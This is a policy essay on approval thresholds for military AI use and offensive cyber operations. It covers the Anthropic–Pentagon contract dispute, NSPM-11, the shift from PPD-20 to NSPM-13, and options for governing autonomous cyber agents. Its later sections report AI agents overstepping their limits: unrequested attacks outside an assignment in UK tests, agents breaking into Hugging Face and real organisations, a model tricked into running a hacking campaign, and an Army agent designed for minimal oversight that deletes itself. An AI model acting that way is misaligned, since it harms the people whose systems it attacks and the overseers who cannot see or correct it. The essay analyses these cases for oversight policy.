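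Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, and Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans. A promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does, and privacy rules assume limits on how much anyone can read. A model could search and combine records on millions of people, including data the government had bought from private companies, and might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

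The company also denied that it was exercising a veto and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. This answers much of the argument about accountability, because a vendor does not control a department that can leave. But leaving took months, during which the Pentagon depended on a company whose terms it had rejected. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

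The need for democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, but it does not justify Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, including in work unrelated to defence. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised that order.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ultimatum. It published the main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that they contained more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI named the same two forbidden uses and added a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

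OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". It forbids using them to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Anthropic's ban had no such condition. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, OpenAI's clause may rule out very little. The company says that its models must stay within the laws and policies in force when it signed, even if the government later loosens them. The published text supports this best for weapons testing, where it cites the January 2023 directive by date, but it gives no date in the clause on human control.

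OpenAI kept more control over how its models run. The Pentagon uses them through the cloud, and OpenAI operates and can update its own safety software. Engineers with security clearances help the government, and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not provide. This should prevent a drone that has lost its radio link from using OpenAI's models, though a connected weapon could in principle take instructions from the cloud.

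The two companies had therefore protected similar limits in different ways. Anthropic had a firm promise that it could not enforce, while OpenAI accepted a weaker promise but kept the technical ability to stop some uses. If the Pentagon had mainly worried about a vendor interfering with operations, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more than Anthropic's.

On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to the contract. The Pentagon agreed not to use OpenAI's models for deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. This addressed part of the gap that Amodei had described. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

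OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also wrote that other developers had reduced or removed their models' safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, though OpenAI stood to benefit from that comparison. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He may have been right, but a supplier that raises no objection in negotiations may still have limits in its contract or model. In January, Hegseth had issued an order that steered all the vendors towards the clause Anthropic refused.

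### Whether any rule for using AI became stricter

The dispute moved one decision to a higher level. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years when, in early 2026, the defence secretary and then the president took charge of deciding whether the military would accept them. But they were deciding on a contract and a supplier, and neither required a more senior official to approve the use of AI in autonomous weapons or surveillance.

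Removing Claude left the Pentagon with fewer restrictions on weapons. Anthropic's contract had banned lethal autonomous warfare, so no officer could have approved using Claude for it without breaking the agreement. With a supplier that accepts all lawful uses, the Pentagon can pursue the same capability through its ordinary process, including senior review where it applies. The dispute did not make that review stricter.

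OpenAI's addition on surveillance is the best evidence of a stricter rule. NSA analysts cannot use the company's models under the existing agreement, so someone with authority over contracts would have to negotiate a new one before they could. OpenAI made the change within three days of Trump's post, when the dispute was at its most public, so attention may well have contributed to it. The company said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. However, the rule covers only one supplier, and a new agreement could let NSA analysts use the models without senior approval for each task.

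### Vendor control and contract termination under NSPM-11

Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in June 2026 with NSPM-11, the order on AI in national security that also called for an update of Directive 3000.09. The order requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade such a system, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to meet these requirements "through contractual clauses or other means".

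Read literally, the policy covers more than Anthropic's restrictions. A company that can update its own safety software, as OpenAI says it can, may be able to block a use the military wants. A refusal trained into the model is harder to classify, because it can stop a task even when the company has no access to the system. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will write the policy into contracts, and its effect will depend largely on how they do so.

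The order has a rule on ending contracts with suppliers, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policy. The rule applies as far as the law permits. Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. An agency head who grants a waiver must personally report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

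Breaking Defense interpreted the termination rule as aimed at Anthropic, and the waiver as a way to keep using Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The NSA was already using Mythos, and senior officials had been discussing it with the company since April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court. The government was willing to make exceptions for a supplier it called a risk when it strongly wanted the product.

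The waiver involves senior officials only in the choice of supplier. An agency that wants a model from a blacklisted company needs an exception, which its head must report to the White House. NSPM-11 requires no such report if the agency gets the same capability from a supplier that accepts all lawful uses, however risky the task. The order therefore makes it harder to use a supplier that imposes limits than one that doesn't.

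The order has a reasonable purpose besides punishing Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* presents it as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on technology that it did not design and cannot easily give up. Any government would want to know that a supplier cannot switch off a system during a war. But a rule against remote shutdown would have been enough for that, and Anthropic was already unable to shut systems down remotely.

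### What public attention changed

The Pentagon privately demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses in September 2025, months before the dispute reached the news, so public attention did not create its wish for fewer limits. But attention may have made the government's response much harsher. Judge Lin found no mention of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in the record until the argument became public, and she concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about the designation it reviewed, holding that Anthropic had lost its place because it refused the contract terms.

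If Lin is right, political attention lowered the barrier to military use of AI by making it politically harder to defend a restriction in public. Trump's post presented the dispute as a company trying to "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", and when a dispute is framed that way, a president benefits politically from removing limits. On the majority's account, the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic even if the argument had stayed private. The usage restriction still failed to move decisions about operations to more senior officials, but on this account publicity was not the cause.

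Retired military leaders, former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. These groups are organised and well informed, so their views are a poor guide to what voters think. The 2020 Ipsos poll suggests that most people in the countries surveyed would share Anthropic's dislike of lethal autonomous weapons, but it did not cover whether a company or a government should set the limit.

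Other suppliers have reason to be careful. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Yet the company went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A supplier with that much other business can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but one that depends on defence contracts probably cannot.

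Congress had an early chance to intervene. The law that Lin applied requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out, and Congress did not ask for more. After NSPM-11 appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A Senate bill covers how the Pentagon's large AI suppliers would report incidents. Hearings and incident reports could make officials more cautious, but the same people would still have the power to approve military uses of AI.

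## Offensive cyber operations: from White House approval to delegation

Offensive cyber operations are actions in another party's networks meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy systems or data. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms already let the Pentagon use Claude for them, so the two sides had no reason to fight over this use. These operations have never faced a campaign like the ones against landmines or autonomous weapons. Yet from 2012 to 2018 an American attack on another country's networks in peacetime normally needed the president's approval. Donald Trump then let the defence secretary approve many such attacks, while public concern about hacking was growing.

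### What needed the president's approval in 2012

Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, or PPD-20, in October 2012. It was secret until June 2013, when The Guardian published a copy leaked by Edward Snowden. The directive, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required "specific Presidential approval" for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", meaning loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact. The rule covered spying as well as attacks. But the head of the agency planning the operation judged how likely such consequences were, so an agency that did not expect them did not have to seek the president's approval.

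A separate rule about consent probably sent more decisions to the president. The United States had to get permission from any country where it expected an operation to have effects, and from any country hosting the American computers used to carry it out. Without consent, an operation could go ahead only if it was part of a military action the president had already approved, was a defensive measure justified by the right of self-defence, or received an exception from the president himself. An adversary would not consent to an attack on its own networks, so an offensive operation against a country the United States was not at war with would normally have needed that exception.

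Before a request got that far, other agencies examined it. If the military's Cyber Command wanted to disable a server that a hostile spy agency was renting in a friendly country, for example, planners had to consult the State Department and the senior American intelligence officer in that country. They also had to check with the intelligence agencies whether the attack would interfere with their work. If the agencies could not agree on a question of policy, it went to an interagency committee, then to the departments' deputy heads, and finally to the cabinet officials. Their decisions were supposed to be broad enough to guide later proposals with similar risks, so a second, similar operation might have moved faster.

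PPD-20 also let the defence secretary order a defensive operation against an imminent threat or an attack in progress if there was no time to reach the president. Other agency heads could do the same under procedures the president had approved. The action had to be non-lethal, limited to what was necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the official had to report it to the president as soon as feasible. This exception was far narrower than Eisenhower's secret nuclear instructions because it excluded the most dangerous operations.

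### Why the White House kept control

The directive required officials to weigh risks that included retaliation, loss of intelligence, harm to the stability of the internet, damage to relations with other countries and the creation of "unwelcome norms of international behavior". It also warned that even a subtle operation could have effects far from its target, because networks are connected.

Most of these concerns apply even to operations the public never hears about. The concern about norms comes closest to stigma, but it was about what other governments would feel free to do if the United States did it first.

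Public attention probably played little part. The first press report on PPD-20 came about a month after Obama signed it. FCW's *New rules for cyber warfare put the military on the offense* (2012), which summarised that report, presented the directive as giving the military more freedom. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) told the public little more than that the policy existed and was classified. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity* describes how the National Security Agency refused the privacy group's request for the text, and says such secrecy has hindered public debate. Officials did have to consider whether an operation would need a public communications plan, and they knew secrets could get out because Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, had been public knowledge since 2010.

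PPD-20 may not have raised the approval threshold. It replaced a 2004 directive that the government has never released. According to a footnote in PPD-20, the older directive already had a category for operations with significant consequences, called "sensitive offensive cyber operations". The president may therefore have had to approve the riskiest operations before 2012. The directive's leak in 2013 did not change the rule either, and PPD-20 stayed in force for another five years.

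### Trump's delegation to the defence secretary

Trump replaced PPD-20 on 15 August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains secret. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, Ney (2020), the Pentagon's general counsel, said the memorandum allows "the delegation of well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations. In *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, Lin (2022) quotes a Joint Staff official as saying that some decisions would always stay with the president.

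The best public account of the new approval threshold comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The Washington Post. They said the military could skip the lengthy approval process for actions below the "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic impact (quoted in PJ Media, 2018). This is close to Obama's list but omits retaliation and diplomatic harm. If the summary is complete, the new policy dropped the two consequences that would most concern the State Department.

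John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had pushed for the change. In his memoir he wrote that the administration needed to replace Obama's rules with a "more agile, expeditious decision-making structure". He also called the interagency process "frozen solid". The passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Here's what John Bolton had to say about cybersecurity policy* shows that he was describing the 2018 negotiations over the new policy, though the phrase is often taken to describe how slowly operations won approval under PPD-20. He wrote that the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies wanted to keep constraints on the Pentagon, while the Pentagon wanted no oversight from anyone, including the White House. The dispute was over who would control the operations, and public disapproval of them played no part in it.

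The public attention that did exist favoured looser rules. Bolton announced the change at the White House's *Press Briefing on the National Cyber Strategy* (2018). He began with attacks that reporters already knew about, including the WannaCry ransomware, which had infected hundreds of thousands of machines in 150 countries, and an attack that had shut down services in Atlanta. When a reporter asked about protecting the coming midterm elections, he gave the repeal of PPD-20 as part of the answer, saying, "Our hands are not tied as they were in the Obama administration." He maintained that the aim was to deter adversaries and that the administration did not want more offensive operations for their own sake.

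Congress had moved in the same direction that summer. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 affirmed the defence secretary's authority to conduct cyber operations and authorised active defence against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It also classed secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which exempted them from the covert action law, under which the president must personally approve each programme. Voters had heard a good deal about hacked cities and elections, but *The Domestic Legal Framework*, published by the Hoover Institution, observes that Congress and the executive built the legal structure for these operations "with little fanfare and less public notice".

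Some specialists supported the delegation but were not confident it would work. A 2018 article in The Cipher Brief, written as a memo to the president, advised him to approve it as an experiment and require the Pentagon to report back repeatedly on results. It warned that more aggressive operations might lead adversaries to retaliate rather than back down, and that adversaries might see the American operations as the provocation.

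### How many operations there were

In April 2019 a senior defence official told reporters that he could count the cyber operations from the previous eight to ten years on "less than two fingers", and that there had been "many more" since August 2018. C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019) reports that neither he nor his colleagues would give a number.

The first figure is hard to believe as it stands. Chesney (2019) pointed out in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations* that Cyber Command had been attacking the Islamic State's networks for years. He suggested that the official had counted that whole campaign as one approval, or had left out operations in support of a war. The text of PPD-20 supports either reading, because it let commanders conduct cyber operations as part of a military action the president had already approved. Ney describes one such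 operation from 2017, when American forces in Iraq disrupted communications at an enemy command post. The fighters moved to backup sites, which exposed their command network to air strikes. The old rule therefore mainly restricted operations outside declared fighting and left commanders at war much freer.

The only later figure comes from 2025, when Cyber Command's acting head, Lieutenant General William Hartman, told a House panel that the command had carried out more than 6,000 successful operations the year before, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* (2025). This figure is not comparable because it may include gathering intelligence and preparing for later attacks, which officials in 2019 said made up much of the daily work.

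The lower threshold very likely led to more operations, but other things had also changed. By 2018, Cyber Command had more experienced staff, a new strategy of confronting hackers outside American networks, and the support of the new law. One known operation that year cut off internet access at a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election.

### Seventeen months before Congress saw the memorandum

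Leaders of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked for NSPM-13 in February 2019. The Obama administration had shown them its rules, according to the committee's senior Republican, Mac Thornberry, but the Trump administration was reluctant to do the same. Congress required the administration to hand over the document in that year's defence act, and members read it in March 2020. Representative Jim Langevin, who led the effort, complained in C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020) that it had taken "over 17 months".

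After reading NSPM-13, Langevin said he was more confident that "the necessary checks are in place". In MeriTalk's *Langevin calls Hill oversight on cyber absolutely essential*, he said he supported the memorandum and its more assertive strategy. The legislators who paid most attention to the approval rule wanted to inspect it, but did not ask for decisions to go back to the president. The same defence act required the Pentagon to send Congress a written summary of the previous year's named cyber operations, but did not require it to ask Congress for permission to conduct them.

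### The State Department's attempt to win back a say

The next challenge came from inside the government. An operation against Russian hackers may pass through computers in a friendly country, and diplomats wanted a say in whether and how to tell that country. Under the 2018 rules, according to a Washington Post report cited by Lin, the Pentagon could override the State Department's objection without explanation and without the White House knowing. The State Department and other agencies also thought the rules took too little account of human rights and of the private companies whose equipment the military was using.

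When Joe Biden's administration began to review the policy, the two chairs of a congressional commission on cyber security, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, objected. They wrote to Biden in April 2022 that weakening NSPM-13 would signal to adversaries that the United States was unwilling to use its cyber weapons. Their letter, published in *Cyberspace Solarium Co-Chairs Urge President Biden to Maintain Cyberdeterrence Posture* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2022), relies on press reports for its claim that the faster process helped to limit Russian interference in the 2018 and 2020 elections.

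The Pentagon kept most of its authority over offensive cyber operations, including the defence secretary's power to approve them. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the revised memorandum that went to Biden in November 2022 required the Pentagon to give the White House details of its plans well before an operation. Other agencies could challenge a plan through a "documented dispute resolution process", which let officials outside the military force a discussion and put their objections on record. Cyber Command's work against Russian hackers after the invasion of Ukraine had strengthened the Pentagon's case for keeping its authority, because acting quickly seemed to have helped.

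The argument for fast approval is strongest when the target is about to disappear. Hackers can abandon a server within hours, so an approval that takes weeks would come too late. But most of the State Department's concerns could be settled earlier, when planners first choose a type of target or a country to work through. The requirement to send plans to the White House in advance works fairly well for settling these concerns early, but it would be much less useful for an unplanned operation.

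Lin argued that the president should approve some cyber operations and the Pentagon others. Requiring presidential approval for every operation makes little sense because, unlike a nuclear strike, a cyber operation can have effects almost as small as the attacker likes. Lin wanted the government to publish examples of operations that do need the president's approval, starting with any likely to affect an adversary's nuclear command systems, but no such list has appeared.

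The delegation has survived changes of the party in power, unlike American limits on antipersonnel mines. Biden's review added some checks, and members of both parties defended the delegation. Nobody has published comparable approval rules for Russia or China, so it is impossible to tell whether their leaders have loosened control in the same way.

### Private companies and the August 2026 memorandum

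On 12 August 2026 Trump extended the power to approve offensive operations beyond the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which vetted American companies can help spy on and attack foreign criminal groups online. Two executive directors run the programme, one chosen by the attorney general and the other by the secretary of homeland security. A company cannot act until they have reviewed the proposed operation and approved it in writing, and neither director can approve an operation without first coordinating with the other.

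The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text names nobody else in the programme who can approve one, although there is also a classified annex. The table compares this limit on the directors with the earlier limits.

| Likely consequence | 2012: needed the president | 2018: outside the faster process, as reported | 2026: the directors cannot approve |
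|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Yes | Yes | Yes, and serious injury |
| Use of force under international law | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Major physical damage | Yes | Yes | Only if it amounts to force |
| Serious economic harm | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Retaliation | Yes | Not mentioned | Not listed |
| Serious diplomatic harm | Yes | Not mentioned | Not listed |

The comparison is rough, because the 2026 programme covers only criminal groups and its procedures must include consultation with the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Still, two programme directors can now approve some operations that would have needed the president's approval under Obama's list. The new rule is stricter than a general delegation in that the directors must sign for each operation. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime*, by the law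 firm Wiley, stresses that companies get no right to "hack back" on their own.

When the directors identify targets, the memorandum tells them to assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. But some criminal hackers work for a state part of the time, and their government might treat an attack on them as an attack on itself. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and about mistakes over who is responsible for an attack.

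The memorandum also leaves unclear who will do the hacking. It refers to companies conducting operations, but it lets the directors approve only those carried out "by personnel of their respective departments". Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) suggests that this wording may limit the companies to proposing targets and building tools. The operating procedures, due by 11 October, were supposed to fill in such details.

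Public anger about cybercrime again made it easier to lower the level of approval needed. The White House pointed out that Americans had reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cybercrime in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). In September, DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that a forthcoming military strategy would also emphasise offensive operations, artificial intelligence and closer ties to industry.

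### Why the UN norms did not keep approval high

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law. The General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. In 2018 the United States lowered the level of approval needed for offensive cyber operations.

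The norms are voluntary and cover particular targets and kinds of harm, not cyber operations as such, whereas the Ottawa Convention bans every antipersonnel mine. An official could approve cutting off a troll farm's internet access and still claim to respect the norms, because doing so damages no power grid. The norms also do not specify who in a government should give permission.

States also disagree about the law behind the norms. Ney acknowledged that they have no consensus on when an operation becomes unlawful interference in another country's affairs. Legal doubt can raise the level at which a decision is made, but at the Pentagon it mostly gave lawyers more work. Ney said commanders needed advice "notwithstanding any lack of agreement among States", so his staff reasoned from the rules for other kinds of warfare.

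Other countries' violations weakened the norms further. Bolton's 2018 strategy promised more offensive operations as a way to promote responsible behaviour. The Cipher Brief cited North Korean and Russian attacks "well beyond international norms" as a reason to delegate authority. People who blame a rival for breaking a norm may want their own government to respond faster.

A stigma against cyber operations would have needed something visible, and most operations stay secret. Even when a system visibly fails, outsiders often cannot tell an attack from a fault. Few deaths have been publicly traced to a cyber operation, and there are no photographs like those of children injured by mines. Some deaths may also be attributed to other causes. For example, anyone killed in the air strikes that followed the 2017 operation in Iraq would be recorded as a casualty of bombing.

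## Autonomous cyber operations: what a restriction would send upward

The Pentagon's senior review does not apply to an AI agent that attacks computer networks. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools to carry out a long task by itself. Only Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the review, and the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Its requirements for human judgement and realistic testing therefore do not cover such an agent either.

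Deleting the exclusion might change little, because a lawyer could argue that an agent disabling a server falls under the directive's exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Pentagon would probably have to narrow this exemption too in order to require the three signatures for most cyber agents. The update that Trump ordered in June could have made both changes, but no new text had appeared by early December.

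An American officer who wants an agent to act in a foreign network therefore needs permission under the general rules for cyber operations, chiefly Trump's secret 2018 memorandum. Nothing officials have disclosed about those rules treats an AI agent differently from a human hacker. NSPM-11, the White House order of June 2026, requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. The published text does not specify which rank may let an agent act alone. Stricter rules may exist in secret, because the order also called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days.

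### The board inside Army Cyber Command

The clearest public account of who makes that choice comes from Army Cyber Command, which runs the army's cyber operations. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may perform a task unsupervised. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human was still in the loop for all of the agents' work. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said, according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*.

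According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the agents' missions include attacking networks as well as defending them, and Eubank's staff give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. So the decision to attack a network may go as high as the defence secretary or the president, while a headquarters within one service decides whether a person must check the agent's steps. The board has a reason to be careful, because its command would have to answer for a failure, but the command also benefits when agents work faster.

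The army is also looking for an agent with much less supervision. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes documents that Sam Biddle of The Intercept uncovered about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. According to the project's web page, the agent must operate "with minimal human oversight". Operators could set in advance what it attacks and where. It would look for other targets on the same network, report back as little as possible and delete itself when finished.

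Outsiders do not know whether a working version exists, and the army did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage. The design is hard to reconcile with the White House's requirement for control, because people can't correct an agent when they can't see what it is doing.

### How the subject became prominent

In November 2025 an AI company disclosed that hackers linked to a state had tricked its model into doing most of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. People intervened at only a few points, according to an article by Burak Oktenli for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The campaign is rare evidence of how another country's operators use AI agents, but it does not show who approved their use. Seven months later, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI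 would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months.

AI companies had begun to limit access to their most capable models. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026 because misuse could severely harm the economy and national security. It estimated that similar tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. It planned to limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The publicly available version refuses advanced cyber requests.

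The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's Astra before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This suggests that an official could approve a limited mission and get a wider one, although the test did not reproduce a military operation.

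AI systems had already carried out real intrusions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. That month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had also probed US government websites. Help Net Security reports that AI agents also broke into Australian government computers.

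The alarm over these incidents was mainly about companies losing control of their agents, and few people were objecting to a military use. Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A listener could conclude either that armies should avoid such agents or that they need better ones. Brandon Pugh, the army's principal cyber adviser, drew the second conclusion in October. "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," he told a conference, MeriTalk reports.

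### What governments did in response

No published response to the incidents changed who may approve a military cyber operation. On 25 September the United States announced an agreement with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents and a wider dialogue on the technology, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). One government could use the channel to explain to the other that an agent had escaped its limits, but the channel does not cover who inside either government may launch an operation.

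The four bills that House Republicans introduced in November concern civilian agencies. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, with no power to regulate. Another would help agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, restrict what those agents can access, and shut them off. A military version of the second bill would be useful for an agent on the military's own networks, but much harder to apply to one hidden in someone else's.

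A Senate proposal would bring more people into military hacking. Segye Ilbo's *美상원, 민간기업에 군사 해킹 작전 허용 법안 추진*, a Korean newspaper report based on Bloomberg's, describes a pilot programme in the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. From March 2027 to the end of 2030, private companies directed by Cyber Command would break into systems that the military wanted to target, but would not disrupt or destroy them. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest at the Iran war, and it was still stalled when War on the Rocks published *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* before the midterm elections.

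Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take over the defence committees in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They could write an approval rule for AI agents into law, although the War on the Rocks article notes that the Trump administration has refused to follow some of Congress's recent directions.

### Four possible restrictions

The strictest rule would ban autonomous cyber operations unless the president made an exception, much as Ford's order does for tear gas. It would cover every step taken in a foreign network without a person's approval, even mapping the network, so officials would soon want a narrower definition. They might exclude spying, even though spies and attackers often start with the same access to a network. A unit could also have a junior operator click "approve" at every step, which would take the operation outside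 the ban without adding much human judgement.

The ban would bind the government whatever model it used, so switching to another company's model would not avoid it. But the president could weaken the ban by approving a whole campaign at once, as George W. Bush did with tear gas in Iraq. If such approvals were rare, the president would see few requests and could examine each one properly, but if they became routine, commanders would still make most of the decisions.

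A second approach would set the approval threshold by the expected effect, as Obama's PPD-20 did. A commander might approve small, reversible disruption, the defence secretary serious damage, and the president anything likely to kill people or provoke retaliation. But someone would have to predict the effect before the agent had chosen its steps. Oktenli points out that steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm. Experts told The Intercept that an agent might pass through a water utility or a small business on the way to its target, so a forecast of the effect on the target alone would leave out some of the people at risk.

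Planners could keep the forecast low by splitting a campaign into several small operations, or they could ask for one approval to cover every "low-effect" mission against a country. Another supplier's model would need the same approval, though its behaviour might be harder to predict. Oktenli proposes tying an agent's freedom to the importance of the systems it affects. The agent could act alone where the stakes were low and the effects reversible, but would need a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. This rule would be easier to check than a forecast, because a list of protected systems, such as hospitals and power grids, can be drawn up before the operation starts.

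A third approach would follow Directive 3000.09 and let the degree of autonomy determine who must approve. Senior Pentagon officials would review any agent that could pick its own targets, copy itself to other machines or keep operating without contact with its operators. As described, ECHOTRIBBLE would probably meet all three conditions. But its operators could set what it attacks and where, and the army might argue that the operators, rather than the agent, had chosen the targets. Under the directive's logic, that would make the agent semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review.

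One approval would also cover every later use of the same agent, leaving individual operations to commanders. The directive's rule that substantial changes need a new review would be hard to apply, because Eubank's staff reconsider daily and weekly what their agents may do, and retrain agents that make mistakes. Officials would have to either sign new approvals constantly or treat most changes as minor. Replacing the underlying model with another supplier's should count as a substantial change, but a unit in a hurry might treat it as a minor upgrade.

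The degree of autonomy is also a poor guide to danger. A person can shut down a hospital's computers with one command, while an agent that works alone for a week may only make a list of machines. An agent's general record may not be much of a guide either. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* notes that Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds.

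The last approach would rely on the developer. The model would refuse certain cyber tasks until a senior official asked the company to lift the restriction and someone at the company agreed. A refusal by the model or a clause in the contract would trigger the need for approval. OpenAI's limits on Astra are similar, except that the company chooses who gets access and no rule requires the request to come from a senior official.

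A restriction on autonomous cyber operations would be the easiest to avoid, because the Pentagon could go to a supplier without one. The Decoder reports that Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have set up a task force to run several companies' models on their most secret networks. NSPM-11 orders faster purchases from multiple vendors. The War on the Rocks essay urges the Pentagon to field agents on models that units control themselves, which would leave no company to ask for approval. And a developer that lifted its restriction for a whole unit might never learn which operations followed.

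The developer's restriction would also conflict with NSPM-11's rule against letting a company block AI that troops depend on. A government-controlled lock might satisfy the order. The company would deliver the model with its most dangerous cyber functions locked, and the Pentagon would decide which office could unlock them, much as the president could with Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons. Oktenli wants the check on an agent's authority to be outside the model, preferably in hardware the agent cannot control, and this lock could work the same way.

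### Two hundred actions a day

The number of decisions matters as much as the rank of the person making them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent in a foreign network proposes 200 actions a day, each of which takes it 18 seconds. An official needs six minutes to read each proposal and decide.

Reviewing 200 actions takes 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. An official who did nothing else for ten hours a day would finish only 100 of each day's 200 proposals. After five days, 500 would be waiting, and the last of them would wait five more working days. To keep up alone, the official would have to decide each one in three minutes. A second official would stop the backlog from growing but would not remove the delay. If each action depends on the result of the one before, an hour's work for the agent takes 21 hours even with a reviewer always on duty.

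Now suppose the official approves one mission instead. The plan specifies the target, the permitted effects, the networks the agent must avoid and an end date ten days away. Lawyers, diplomats and intelligence officers take 24 hours to comment, and the official spends three hours on the plan. During the mission, 2 per cent of the proposed actions, or four a day, fall outside the limits and come back for a decision. Each decision takes 15 minutes.

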